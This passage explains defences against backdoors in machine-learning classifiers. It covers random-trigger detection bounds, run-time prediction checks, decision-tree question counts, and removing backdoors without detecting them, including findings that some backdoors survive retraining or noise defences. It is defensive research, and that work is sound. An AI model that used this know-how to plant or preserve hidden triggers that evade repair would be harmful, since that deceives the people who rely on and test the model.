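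The trigger has to be random. If the attacker could choose the trigger and both functions together, they could make either function look backdoored, and the defender could only guess.

With unlimited computing, the defender's best chance of winning is

max( ½, 1 − Θ(VC · ε) ),

where Θ hides a constant factor. VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the class of functions that the attacker can choose from, the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of labels. Defence works when ε is much smaller than 1/VC.

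The defender predicts the suspicious input's label from other inputs. It labels a random sample with the function it received, learns a new function from these labels, and checks whether the two functions agree on the suspicious input. It repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. The backdoored function f* rarely differs from the clean function f, so most samples contain no backdoored labels. The predictions therefore usually agree with f and disagree with f* on the backdoored input x*.

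This run-time defence is efficient if an efficient algorithm can learn the class of functions. But the sample must be much larger than the VC dimension, which can be in the millions for a neural network, so a small clean dataset would not be enough. Christiano and colleagues also prove that efficient defence is impossible for general circuits of moderate size, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Moving the test to run time therefore avoids only some of the cryptographic limits.

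Sometimes the defender can do better by examining how the function works. Christiano and colleagues show this for decision trees, which reach a label through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 final branches and its inputs are random strings of bits. The probability that an input needs more than 20 questions is at most 1,000/2²¹, or about 0.05%. If a backdoor may change the labels of only a fraction 2⁻⁶⁰ of inputs, the honest and backdoored trees must together use at least 60 questions to label the trigger. The honest tree almost always uses 20 or fewer, in which case the backdoored tree must use at least 40. The defender can therefore reject any input that needs more than 20.

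### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A defender can also try to make a backdoor harmless without finding out whether it exists. Christiano and colleagues describe concurrent work on this problem by Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2024). In one version, the defender queries a possibly backdoored model and must produce a label that is accurate on average, without having to recognise the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues found efficient methods for functions that are close to linear or polynomial. In another version, the defender must produce a whole clean model, and they did this for functions largely described by a few large Fourier coefficients.

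The linear case shows why this can work. A linear function satisfies f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for every r, so the defender can choose r at random and calculate the value at x without running the model on x. If r and x + r are each equally likely to be any input, a backdoor that affects 0.1% of inputs will spoil the calculation at most 0.2% of the time. Repeating the calculation with other values of r and taking the most common result makes an error even less likely. Neural networks are generally not close to linear, so the method does not extend directly to an image classifier.

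Practical repairs have no such guarantee. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a defence that adds random noise to each input before classifying it. The defender has to know roughly how large the attacker's changes are, and an attacker who knows about the noise can prepare for it. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that their signature backdoors can survive further training by gradient descent.

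Choudhary and colleagues retrained the final layers of their backdoored networks on a few hundred clean images. The attack success rate fell from 75.0% to 4.9% for one group of traffic-sign classifiers. It stayed above 99% for two of the three architectures trained on small photographs, even though clean accuracy improved or held steady. A tester who cannot find the trigger cannot measure the attack success rate, and so cannot tell which of these outcomes a repair has achieved.
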